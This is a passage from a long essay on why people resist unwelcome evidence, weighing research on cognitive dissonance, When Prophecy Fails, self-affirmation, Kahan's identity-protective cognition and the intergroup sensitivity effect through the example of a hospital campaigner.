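Writing the essay made a difference, but having a choice did not. The extra shift was small, about half a point. Students who argued against their own views also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about other policies. But among the students who chose to argue for the unpopular policy, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to it. We would expect the opposite if people changed their minds to relieve discomfort, though Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to study feelings.

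The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They argue that the comparison was weak because students who were told to write still felt fairly free, and that reanalyses by other researchers found more attitude change among people who felt freer. They also object that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 article produced the predicted attitude change. The reanalyses are less persuasive than a difference between randomly assigned groups would be, because students who felt freer may have differed in other ways, such as by disliking the policy less to begin with.

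For the nurse, the result that held up may matter more than the one that failed. If she writes speeches for the campaign, she will probably come to believe its claim a little more. This might be because inconsistency bothers her, or because anyone who thinks up arguments for a claim will find some of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, which involves no threat to the self.

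### The story of "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known evidence that sacrifice hardens belief comes from an older study. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group covertly, along with several paid observers. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world. The believers, who had avoided publicity until then, began to seek it eagerly.

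Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed, and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine in September, and the researchers' notes from 18 December mention a great deal of proselytizing. Yet the book describes a long conversation with a cemetery salesman in early December as part of a period of little recruitment, and a similar one with an airman on 18 December as a sign of the new zeal.

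The researchers also helped to cause what they described. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken, pretending to be losing his faith, asked for help. Laughead described everything he had given up, saying "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin, visibly cheered, wrote the message about the world being spared.

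The belief did not last long. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that their spirits had been lifted up. Her later followers compiled 24 books of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in any of them. Researchers who followed other groups after failed prophecies mostly found that conviction or recruitment declined.

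Some of this is open to dispute. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally gave up the prophecy, and much of the evidence about them is that they stopped mentioning it. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the leaders' commitment to UFOs in general had deepened, and that a flawed study does not refute the idea of dissonance. The Harmon-Joneses note that the theory never predicted that believers' convictions would always grow firmer or stay that way. They also cite a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, in which Christians who accepted the truth of an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then expressed stronger belief in his divinity.

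Laughead's speech is still evidence of ego defence, though he gave it to a man who was begging for reassurance and may also have been trying to keep a friend in the group. Michigan State University had dismissed him that month for promoting Martin's teachings, and he gave his losses as a reason not to doubt, as we would expect if he was defending his ego after a sacrifice. Martin's remark to the editor looks like another form of self-protection, one that can occur even when someone gives up a belief. She abandoned the prophecy but also revised her account of what she had believed, which made her mistake seem smaller.

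### Affirmation as a test of the cause

None of this evidence shows that a threat to the self makes people reject arguments against their group's positions. The most direct test is to reduce the threat while keeping the argument the same.

In 1988 the psychologist Claude Steele proposed self-affirmation theory, which holds that people protect a general sense of being good and capable, not each belief separately. A threat to one part of that self-image should therefore matter less if another part feels secure. In a typical experiment, some participants write about an important personal value and a time they lived up to it, while others do a neutral writing task. If the first group then responds more openly to an unwelcome argument, neither the evidence nor their prior beliefs can explain the difference, because the essay had nothing to do with the issue.

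Early results were encouraging. *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) reports that, in experiments on capital punishment, people found evidence against their own position more persuasive after affirming themselves. In a further experiment on abortion, affirmed participants were more critical of an advocate on their own side and less sure of their own views. In 2007 Cohen and other colleagues found that affirmation made people's judgements of a report criticizing American foreign policy depend less on their politics. It also made people more willing to compromise in a negotiation over abortion. Both effects appeared only when the experimenters had drawn attention to participants' political identity or convictions.

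In *Going Along Versus Getting It Right*, Binning, Brick and colleagues applied the same idea to conformity. They proposed that people follow their group's opinions, even when the evidence suggests the group is misinformed, partly to preserve their sense of integrity. If they are right, people who seem loyal to their group are sometimes defending their view of themselves.

Experimenters can also affirm the group by asking people to write about a value that their team or nation holds. David Sherman and colleagues found that members of sports teams who did this were less inclined to explain wins and losses in their team's favour. But in experiments in Israel and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, published in 2011, Sabina Čehajić-Clancy and colleagues found that affirming oneself made people more willing to admit that their group had done wrong, while affirming the group did not. This fits the idea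 that people were protecting themselves more than the group, but affirming the group may also have reminded them to be loyal to it.

Later, larger tests of self-affirmation in politics have mostly failed to find an effect. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues gathered 11 experiments by eight research teams. They asked other researchers for unpublished studies, whatever the results, and included every one they were offered. The experiments covered factual beliefs, conspiracy theories, hostility between parties and trust in news. Self-affirmation had no overall effect, and no extra effect on the people who should have felt most threatened. With every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate of that extra effect was 0.00, plus or minus about 0.01.

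Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who had earlier reported the backfire effect, ran three of the experiments. In their 2019 article, clear graphs of the facts reduced false beliefs, while affirmation had inconsistent effects.

Many of the earlier political experiments were small, and their positive results often appeared only under conditions that changed from one study to the next. Chance findings in such studies are easy to mistake for real effects, particularly if researchers tend to publish only the successes. Lyons and colleagues also point out that the 2007 research compared affirmed participants with people who had described failing to live up to an important value. The difference between the groups may therefore partly reflect harm done to the comparison group.

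However, the failures do not show that ego defence is rare. Several of the 11 experiments did not present participants with an argument, and the outcomes varied so much that Lyons and colleagues urge caution about the pooled figure. Researchers seldom check whether the writing exercise has made people feel more secure, because asking could change how they feel. Most of the experiments also did not deliberately create a threat. An American answering survey questions about the opposing party may have little personal pride at stake, unlike a nurse who has campaigned for years. Affirmation may also have mixed effects, because feeling better about oneself might make a person more open to the other side or more confident in her existing views.

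The causal test has therefore not confirmed that threats to the self explain much ordinary political resistance. Stronger evidence for ego defence comes from the experiments about test results, which show the motive most clearly but involve no group position. The same motive plausibly operates when someone has a strong personal stake in a group's claim, but this is an inference.

### What is left for practice

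Asking people to write about their values at the start of a difficult meeting probably does little harm, but the best evidence suggests it won't make them noticeably more open on political questions.

Zimmermann's results suggest paying more attention to what happens after someone concedes a point. She may concede sincerely and still have drifted back to her old opinion a month later, having forgotten why she changed it. Writing down the evidence and the conclusion at the time, and returning to them later, would guard against this with little effort. Giving people a reason to be accurate, such as a decision that depends on the answer, may also help.

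It is also sensible to ask for people's views before they commit themselves publicly. If the campaigners had discussed the merger study before the nurse gave her first speech, she would have had less to regret. Once she has spoken, criticising her judgement further threatens her view of herself and provides no evidence about the merger, so the discussion should stay on the hospitals and leave her some room to save face.

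## Group defence: keeping one's place among fellow members

Suppose the campaigners make it easy for the nurse to save face, and she no longer minds admitting she was wrong about the merger. She still has to attend the next meeting, where most people are her friends and everyone expects her to say that the unit keeps patients safe.

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition suggests how this expectation could affect what she believes as well as what she says. He argues that some factual claims become badges of membership, so that accepting or rejecting one shows other people whose side a person is on. Most claims never become badges. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues mention the hazards of power lines and the side effects of antibiotics as questions that haven't divided the public into camps. Climate change and gun control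 have, at least in the United States. Kahan expects loyalty to bias people's judgement mainly when the evidence bears on a claim that has become a badge.

### Rational for each person, harmful for everyone

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that defending a group's position against the evidence can make sense for an individual. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate or on government policy, so being wrong about it does her almost no harm. If she disagrees with her friends, relatives and colleagues, she could lose their support, including help finding work. She is better off believing what they believe, whether or not it is true. But if everyone does this, the public can't agree on the evidence it needs to make good decisions. Kahan calls this the tragedy of the science communication commons, after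 the shared pasture that herders ruin because each of them gains by adding one more animal.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people will vote on whether to keep the hospital unit, and the right decision is worth £1,000 to each of them. Each person who judges the evidence fairly raises the chance of a right decision by a tenth of a percentage point. A resident therefore gains £1 from judging the evidence fairly. If doing so would also lose her £50 worth of goodwill among her neighbours, she is better off going along with them. When all 1,000 residents do the same, each loses up to £1,000 to save £50.

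Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) point out in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that "rational" here means only that the belief serves the person's interests, not that it fits the evidence. They also doubt that protecting a badge always serves the person's interests. Scepticism about COVID-19 vaccines became a badge in some conservative American groups, and people who stayed unvaccinated because of it risked their lives. The argument works best for people who have little influence over a question that hardly affects them. It works less well for the nurse, because patients and the local paper listen to her.

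Another difficulty is that the fear of losing her friends gives her a reason to say the right things at meetings, but not to believe them. Kahan answers that holding a belief reliably leads people to act in ways that show their loyalty. This is plausible, since someone who believes the campaign's claim doesn't have to remember to pretend, but it is an extra assumption. The argument about incentives can't establish that people's beliefs change along with their speech.

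### Changing what the evidence means for the group

Kahan tries to show this with the design described earlier, which varies only what the evidence means for the group. He often classifies participants by cultural outlook instead of party, using questions about how society should be organised. Their answers place them on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to value commerce and industry and play down environmental risks, while egalitarian communitarians tend to distrust commerce and take those risks seriously.

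In an experiment reported in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) asked a large sample of Americans whether particular scientists were experts on disputed subjects, and varied the position they attributed to each scientist. A scientist seemed more of an expert to people whose group shared his position. If people do this in everyday life, two groups could each believe that they are following the experts and still disagree about what the experts think.

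However, people who think a scientist's position is probably wrong have an ordinary reason to doubt his competence, just as a patient would doubt a doctor who recommended bleeding for a fever. This design therefore can't separate loyalty from the effect of prior beliefs.

For another experiment, reported in *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues made a film of a demonstration. Participants acted as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building. Half the participants believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, objecting to the "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which kept gay people from serving openly.

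In the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, Kahan writes that the team couldn't find existing footage that would pass for both kinds of protest. So they cut the film from 90 minutes of their own footage, shot when members of the Westboro church, known for preaching against gay people, drew a large crowd of counter-demonstrators in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In a trial run, judges and lawyers believed whichever story the team told them.

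A passage from the article, quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, gives the share of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians.

| Outlook | Believed it was an anti-abortion protest | Believed it was a protest against the military's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
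| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |

Changing the label shifted every group's answers by 21 to 35 percentage points, and fewer members of each group saw blocking when the group was likely to favour the protesters' cause. These are large differences for a question about what happened in a film, though honest expectations about each kind of protester could still explain some of them.

The geoengineering study came closer to changing only the meaning. About 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, read an article reporting that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so planned limits on emissions would not prevent serious harm. The researchers had combined two real articles to make it. Beforehand, each participant saw one of three news stories. In one, scientists responded to the findings by calling for even stricter limits on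 emissions. In another, scientists called for more investment in geoengineering, large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. A control group read about a town that wanted property developers to help pay for traffic lights.

Kahan and colleagues expected the geoengineering story to make the article less threatening to hierarchical individualists, because it presented warming as a problem that industry and invention could solve. Compared with similar people who had read about emission limits, hierarchical individualists who read the story rated the article's validity 0.17 higher on a standardized scale, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower, which brought the two groups' ratings closer together.

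The working paper's abstract goes further and presents information about geoengineering as a way to offset polarization. But the gap between the groups after the geoengineering story was about the same as in the control group. It was smaller only than the gap after the story about emission limits, which had widened it among Americans. The two stories also made no significant difference to how far apart the groups were in their concern about climate change. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, argued that the experiment did not show what the published article claimed, and the objection seems right about the comparison with the control group. Kahan and his co-authors had already responded that real life has no control group, since people hear about climate science while others are proposing things to do about it.

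The study is still fairly good evidence that a policy attached to a finding can affect how people judge the finding. A call for stricter emissions limits gives little information about how fast carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, but it might give some about the scientists. A reader who suspects that scientists who want more regulation are campaigners could distrust the research they endorse without wanting to fit in.

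### Loyalty without a motive

*Party over Policy* (2003), by the social psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, showed how strongly a party's position can affect people's opinions. Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge generous and strict welfare policies. Without knowing the parties' positions, the students judged the policies by their content, and liberals preferred the generous ones. When Cohen told them which policy their party supported, they tended to adopt the party's position even if the policy's content went against their usual views. They denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

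The denials suggest that the students weren't consciously calculating what to say. But a party's support for a policy is also evidence about the policy's merits. A liberal who trusts her party to care about poor families might infer that a strict-looking policy has merits the summary left out. She would then be relying on her party much as people rely on a doctor's recommendation, and she might do so even if nobody would ever learn her answer.

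People can also come to share their group's beliefs because they get their news from the same places. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, found that American conservatives held more false beliefs about the disease than liberals did in March 2020. When the researchers took account of which news outlets people trusted, trust in conservative outlets predicted these beliefs, but being conservative no longer did. The data can't show which came first, so conservatives may have trusted those outlets out of loyalty to their group.

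Most of Kahan's study designs leave a similar question open because, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre explain, people's political identities tend to correlate with their prior beliefs.

The nurse's case has the same ambiguity. If she hears about the hospital mainly from fellow campaigners, she will know the complaints about the managers but very little about how mergers have turned out elsewhere. She could reject the study for that reason, without fearing that she would lose her friends. The experiments show convincingly that groups influence how their members judge evidence, but much less convincingly that fear of losing one's place is the reason.

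### Whether skilled reasoners are more biased

Kahan gives another argument that people are motivated to defend their group's positions. If people disagreed about climate change or guns only because they reasoned badly, good reasoners should agree more. If instead people use their reasoning to protect their place in a group, good reasoners should be better at it and disagree more. He cites surveys in which Americans who scored highest on reasoning tests were the most divided over climate change and gun control.

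Kahan's first experiment on this, in 2013, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. One question in a later version asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the runner is now second. People took the test and then said how far they agreed that it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Kahan led some to believe that people who accept human-caused climate change score higher, and others to believe that sceptics do.

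Participants had a higher opinion of the test when told that people on their own side of the climate debate did well on it. The effect was stronger among those who had scored higher themselves. It was equally strong on the left and the right, although some psychologists, including Jost, have associated biased political reasoning with conservatism in particular. Kahan regards that dispute as unresolved.

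The result warrants caution for two reasons. First, the average score was only 0.65, and the top group in his analysis was everyone who had answered more than one question correctly. Second, someone already convinced that climate sceptics don't think carefully has a reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do better.

The better-known experiment is Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which appeared in a journal in 2017. It tested whether people could read a small table of results. Numeracy means skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Some participants believed that the table came from a trial of a skin cream. Others believed that it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, as in this version:

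| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants did not see the last column. Without it, the ban looks harmful. Among cities with a ban, crime rose in far more than it fell in, and it rose in more cities with a ban than without one. But the percentages show that crime was more likely to fall where there was a ban. Other participants saw the same numbers with the "up" and "down" headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

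Numerate people were much better than others at interpreting data about a skin cream. With data about handguns, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among numerate people than among the rest. Kahan says numerate participants were even more likely than others to reject data that went against their side. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre instead read the results as showing that numerate participants did just as badly as everyone else with such data, and add that the effect seems to wear off among extremely numerate people.

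Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's main criticism concerns the explanation. To a supporter of gun control, the table above seems at first glance to show that bans increase crime. She doesn't like this, so she checks, and if she is good with numbers she finds that the table supports her. An opponent of gun control likes this apparent result and stops there. Kahan and his co-authors give this explanation themselves.

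But in that case neither of them has given evidence too little weight to protect a belief, which is how Kahan defines motivated reasoning, because the supporter calculated correctly and the opponent didn't calculate. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that the experiment shows motivation to reason, and perhaps motivation to avoid reasoning, but no motivated reasoning. They also note that numerate people did the sums for the skin cream, where nothing threatened them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they failed to do them for handguns. The numerate people may have been afraid of what they would find.

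This criticism weakens the experiment as evidence for Kahan's theory, but checking only the results one dislikes is still a bias. Someone who does this for years will overestimate how well the evidence supports her side, even if she never makes a mistake in a calculation. Kunda's broader account of motivated reasoning, in which people search selectively for reasons, covers this case. The distinction also matters in practice, because a person who stopped too early may only need to go back and do the sum.

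Another explanation involves no motive. Numerate people may know more about a disputed subject and have better grounds for their existing beliefs, so that a surprising result makes them doubt its source. This fits the experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which extra time to think strengthened the influence of prior beliefs but not of party.

Other studies disagree on whether the effect exists. Some have found a similar one, including work by Nurse and Grant in 2020 on the risks of climate change. Persson and colleagues did not find it in a preregistered replication in 2021. Neither did Connor and colleagues with a Western European sample, or Lind and colleagues in a study of how people assess the effects of taking in refugees. In 2017, Kahan and Peters had called earlier reports of failures to replicate it greatly exaggerated.

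Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) took such concerns into account in a large random sample of Americans and also found no link between numerical ability and politically biased answers. Across six disputed issues, people did tend to read the numbers correctly more often when the result suited their politics. According to Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, this tendency weakened as numeracy increased.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study a question while people's answers to it were becoming a sign of group membership. Pennycook and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in three countries on 24 March 2020. They combined tests of scientific knowledge, numeracy and cognitive reflection with a test of whether people found random strings of buzzwords profound. In every country, people who did better on these tests held fewer false beliefs about the disease, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.46.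 This was equally true of liberals and conservatives.

By December the American parties had moved much further apart. The correlation between conservatism and false beliefs had risen from 0.31 to 0.51 in the United States, but only from 0.14 to 0.21 in the United Kingdom. Pennycook and colleagues then found some evidence that Americans who did well on the tests were more divided than those who did badly. Even so, better reasoners on both sides held fewer false beliefs and were more willing to be vaccinated.

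Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, surveyed 12,490 people in 17 countries and found no strong evidence that politics changed how analytic thinking related to following or supporting Covid rules. They also found little sign that people's politics affected their behaviour. Kahan's theory predicts an effect only where a claim has become a sign of group membership, so most of these countries are only a weak test of it. The United States in December 2020 was a better test, and the results there were mixed.

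As of 2026, it is reasonable to accept that people tend to read evidence in a way that suits their politics, but to doubt that intelligence makes this worse. The popular claim that intelligence mostly helps people fool themselves goes well beyond the evidence. The surveys Kahan cites do show wider political gaps among skilled reasoners on a few subjects, but this may be because better-informed people have firmer priors on those subjects.

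Professional training may affect political bias differently from general ability. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave the same legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students. The judges were as clearly divided by cultural outlook over climate change as the public. The researchers varied the facts of each problem to provoke politically biased answers about what a law meant. This worked on the public and on law students, but not on judges or lawyers.

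Kahan suggests that professionals learn habits of judgement that protect them within their own field but not outside it. The nurse might therefore judge a wound dressing fairly whatever her friends think, but not a study comparing regions. The judges in the experiment resisted the pull of their politics, but a profession can also have positions of its own, and the experiment did not test whether judges could resist pressure from other judges.

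### How costly dissent is

Kahan's argument about incentives also depends on the penalties being real. He says taking the wrong position could devastate a person's standing, but he doesn't measure how often this happens, in his experiments or elsewhere. Participants in the experiments were answering a researcher's questions and had no reason to think their friends would see the answers, so if they were protecting their place in a group, they were doing it out of habit.

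The psychologists Mohamed Hussein and Christian Wheeler studied these penalties more directly in *Reputational Costs of Receptiveness* (2024). They report that people can think less of a member of their own party for being receptive to the other side's views. This supports an important part of Kahan's argument, and it suggests that a person may be penalized just for listening, before she has changed her mind. But being thought less of in an experiment is much less serious than losing a friend or a job, and people who have known each other for years may forgive a good deal.

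A member who doubts a group's claim probably loses more when more of the group's life is built around it. An American who doubts her party's line on climate change can usually talk to her friends about something else. The campaigners have little reason to meet apart from the hospital unit, so the nurse could lose her place among them even if nobody is unkind to her. People who have given up their ties outside a group, as Charles Laughead had, have more to lose inside it.

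Expecting a penalty can also affect people, even if none would follow. The nurse doesn't know how her friends would react to the study, and she can't easily find out without raising it. If she is too pessimistic, she may go on defending the claim to please friends who would not have minded much if she had dropped it.

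## Group defence: protecting the group's reputation and cause

Suppose the nurse mentions the study to a few friends in the campaign, and they don't mind. She may still dispute the study in public because she thinks the campaign is good for the town and doesn't want to damage it. This is also group defence, but now she fears for the group rather than for her place in it.

She could end up disputing the study in two ways. If a hospital manager brings it up at a public meeting, she may bristle before she has thought about it, simply because he is a manager. Or she may think it over, decide that he is right, and dispute it anyway because she thinks admitting it would help him close the unit. Psychologists seem to have studied the first reaction much more than the second.

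### Criticism from outsiders

People often accept criticism of their group from a fellow member but reject it from outsiders. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson's *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002) reports three experiments on it. Hornsey later found the same pattern among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004). The effect seems specific to criticism. Adelman and Verkuyten's *Rules of engagement* (2020) describes an experiment in which people were equally open to praise of their group from insiders and outsiders.

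Early experiments mostly asked people to rate the criticism or the critic. Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* (2019), instead measured whether people would give up something to answer back. In the first of five experiments, University of Wyoming students read a complaint that students there lacked culture and diversity. Half believed a fellow student had written it, and half believed the writer attended a rival university in Colorado. They had five minutes to write a reply and solve anagrams, so a longer reply left less time for the anagrams.

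In the second experiment, students at the University of Konstanz in Germany read a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant, supposedly written by either a European or an American. After replying, they could spend any time left watching a funny cartoon. The table shows how long students in each experiment spent on their replies.

| Experiment | Replying to an insider | Replying to an outsider |
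|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, anagrams | 90 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Konstanz, cartoon | 116 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Wyoming, anagrams with a prize draw | 115 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Wyoming, anagrams | 120 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Wyoming, anagrams, different rival university | 103 seconds | 122 seconds |

The last two rows exclude students who had first written about a value that mattered to their university. This exercise, a form of group affirmation, clearly reduced the effect in only one of the two experiments.

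In the first experiment, students answering an outsider solved 3.7 anagrams on average, compared with 5.2 for those answering a fellow student. About a fifth of the students answering an outsider criticized the writer personally, while almost nobody in the other group did. Yet the two groups disagreed with the comment itself to about the same extent.

Only the first two differences in the table are statistically significant, the second only barely. The average difference across all five experiments was 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. When each anagram earned a ticket in a prize draw, the gap shrank to nine seconds, so perhaps people defend their group in this way mainly when they have little to lose by it.

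Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judged that most of the classic experiments had been too small. *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* (Thürmer, McCrea and Beck, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,207 participants in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read two comments about their own country and two about another. In each pair, one comment supposedly came from a citizen of the country discussed and the other from a foreigner.

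Participants then decided how many prize-draw tickets each writer deserved, knowing that they would receive half as many themselves. They gave fewer tickets to foreigners who had criticized the participants' country than to compatriots who had, even though this reduced their own chances of winning.

The effect appeared in all three countries but was small, between 0.19 and 0.32 standard deviations depending on the measure. Thürmer and McCrea (2025), in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism*, report that the effect on ratings in earlier research was usually between 0.63 and 1.0. The designs differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the early experiments probably made the effect look larger than it is.

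### Bias or a fair guess about motives

Thürmer and colleagues argue that people who rejected comments from outsiders but not the same comments from insiders must have been engaging in motivated reasoning. But a person with no such motive can also reasonably trust some sources less, as when the nurse suspected that the managers had bought the study. Suppose someone tells the nurse that the campaign's figures are wrong. A fellow campaigner might say this 60% of the time if the figures were wrong and 10% if they were right, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. A manager who wants the unit closed might say it 90% of the time if the figures were wrong and 60% if they were right, which gives a ratio of only 1.5, so the nurse would be right to take the campaigner more seriously.

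This justifies discounting claims she has to take on trust. If the manager gives her the published study, she can check the methods herself, and his motives do not change them. She might reasonably wonder whether he has left out studies that point the other way, but that is a reason to look for them, not to dismiss the study he gave her.

Hornsey's experiments give some support to both views. Australians reacted just as defensively to criticism from foreigners who had lived in Australia for years as to criticism from foreigners who had never been there. He concluded that they were suspicious of the critics' motives, not judging their knowledge. This suspicion may be unfair to a particular foreigner, but it is not absurd, since someone can know a country well and still dislike it.

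If suspicion of motives is the cause, critics should be able to reduce the effect by explaining what they want. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes experiments in which the critic's group made no significant difference once critics stated their intentions. People also thought the criticism less unfair when critics said they wanted to help than when critics seemed to be claiming moral superiority. White, Bray and colleagues, in *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States*, also traced the effect to how legitimate and constructive the criticism seemed, rather than to feelings about the other group. However, people who dislike a criticism may decide afterwards that the critic meant harm, so these judgements could be a result of the defence as well as a cause.

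Some of the reaction may not be group defence. In the 2025 experiment, Canadians and Japanese also objected more to criticism of another country when it came from a foreigner than when it came from someone from that country. If anything, this reaction was stronger than their reaction to foreign criticism of their own country. McCrea, Erion and Thürmer (2021), in *Why punish critical outgroup commenters*, raise the possibility of a general rule of conversation against criticizing other people's groups. Chinese participants showed little or no such reaction on most measures, so their response to criticism of China looks more like group defence. In all three countries, how much people identified with their nation made no consistent difference.

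The comments in the 2025 experiment were also insults and offered no evidence. One called the people of a country dim-witted, and another said they were cheats. Insiders wrote "we" where outsiders wrote "they", so an insider's comment could be read as rueful self-criticism. The experiment is convincing evidence that people dislike foreigners who insult them, but much weaker evidence of how the nurse would respond to a manager with a good study.

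### Conceding a true point

The second route to group defence depends on who is listening. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005) found in *Keeping it in-house* that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticize their group in front of outsiders. In another experiment, people took criticism of their group better from an insider than from an outsider when it was private, but not when the critic addressed a large public audience. Members seem to give each other some freedom to criticize the group, as long as they do it within the group.

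A third set of experiments found that when people thought other members could see their ratings, they became harsher towards insiders who criticized the group, but not towards outsiders who did. This looks more like concern for their own standing than for the group, so people may have both motives.

The nurse could have good reasons for keeping quiet. The study covers only how patients fare after a merger, and she may still think the unit should stay open because elderly patients can't travel far or because the managers have broken earlier promises. A headline such as "Campaigner admits merger is safer" would leave out these other reasons, and voters might conclude the whole campaign was mistaken. She could reasonably expect an honest remark about the study to mislead more people than it informed.

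She could also be wrong. If the managers publish the study anyway, a campaign that has denied it will look dishonest, and people may stop believing its sound arguments too. *Who says we are bad people* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outsiders' criticism when ignoring it might make their group look bad. Concern for a group's reputation can therefore lead its members to concede a point as well as to deny it. If every campaigner who reads the study keeps quiet, the campaign will go on planning around a claim that several of them know is doubtful.

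### Arguments as soldiers

In his blog essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares political arguments to soldiers. People feel obliged to support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, because conceding a point feels like betrayal. On this view, the nurse judges the study by which side it helps, without asking whether it is sound.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014) explains why a true point about one matter could seem so dangerous. He describes a game in which two players argue about a vague concept, such as Israel. One tries to associate it with as many good things as possible, and the other with as many bad things. The winner has an advantage in every later argument about particular policies, because listeners who feel warmly about the concept will look for reasons to agree.

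The concepts are also linked, so someone who admires a public figure may come to like the causes that person supports, or may like the person less because of the causes. If the nurse's town is playing this game over "the unit", a study of patient safety also weakens the argument about travel, although the two are unrelated.

Alexander uses this to explain why people can change the subject in the middle of an argument without anyone objecting. For example, someone asked to defend the existence of a creator may answer that God is just a name for the order and beauty in the universe. This does not support the original claim, but it makes religion sound attractive.

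These are essays rather than studies, but Alexander cites an experiment in which Jonathan Haidt's team hypnotized people to feel disgust at the word "often" and then heard them object to policies described with that word. It suggests that a feeling about a word can affect judgements of whatever comes with it, though hypnosis is very different from ordinary politics. Kahan's geoengineering experiment is closer to ordinary politics, since people judged the same climate article differently depending on which policy a news story had attached to it. The Wyoming students also behaved somewhat as the essays would predict, criticizing the outsider more but not disagreeing more with the comment.

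Other evidence counts against the stronger versions of both accounts. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, people usually moved at least a little towards evidence they didn't like, which they would not do if they argued like soldiers. Some also accepted an awkward fact about the death penalty without changing their overall attitude to it. The essays may describe people arguing in front of an audience better than people reading alone.

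### When critics appeal to the group's own values

Some philosophers define defensiveness by what people do in a conversation, whatever they feel. A defensive person looks for a way to reject a criticism. She may argue against it, but she may also exaggerate it until it is easy to deny, show how hurt she is, or accuse the critic of attacking her. If a patient tells the nurse that the campaign could cost lives, the nurse might ask how anyone dares to say she doesn't care about patients. The conversation would then be about her character instead of whether the patient was right. Defensiveness in this sense can be justified, because some attacks are unfair, but it still tends to stop people from examining the criticism.

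These philosophers argue that it can be especially strong in people who are committed to the value they seem to have breached. The writer bell hooks described a graduate class on feminist theory that she took in 1981. When she pointed out that the reading list had nothing by or about Black, Native American, Hispanic or Asian women, her white classmates reacted so angrily that she found it hard to attend. They then told her that she was the angry one.

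One of the students later apologised in a letter. She had noticed herself contradicting almost everything hooks said, hoping that one mistake would mean hooks might be wrong about everything. Someone with no interest in feminism could have shrugged off the complaint, but these students thought of themselves as working for all women.

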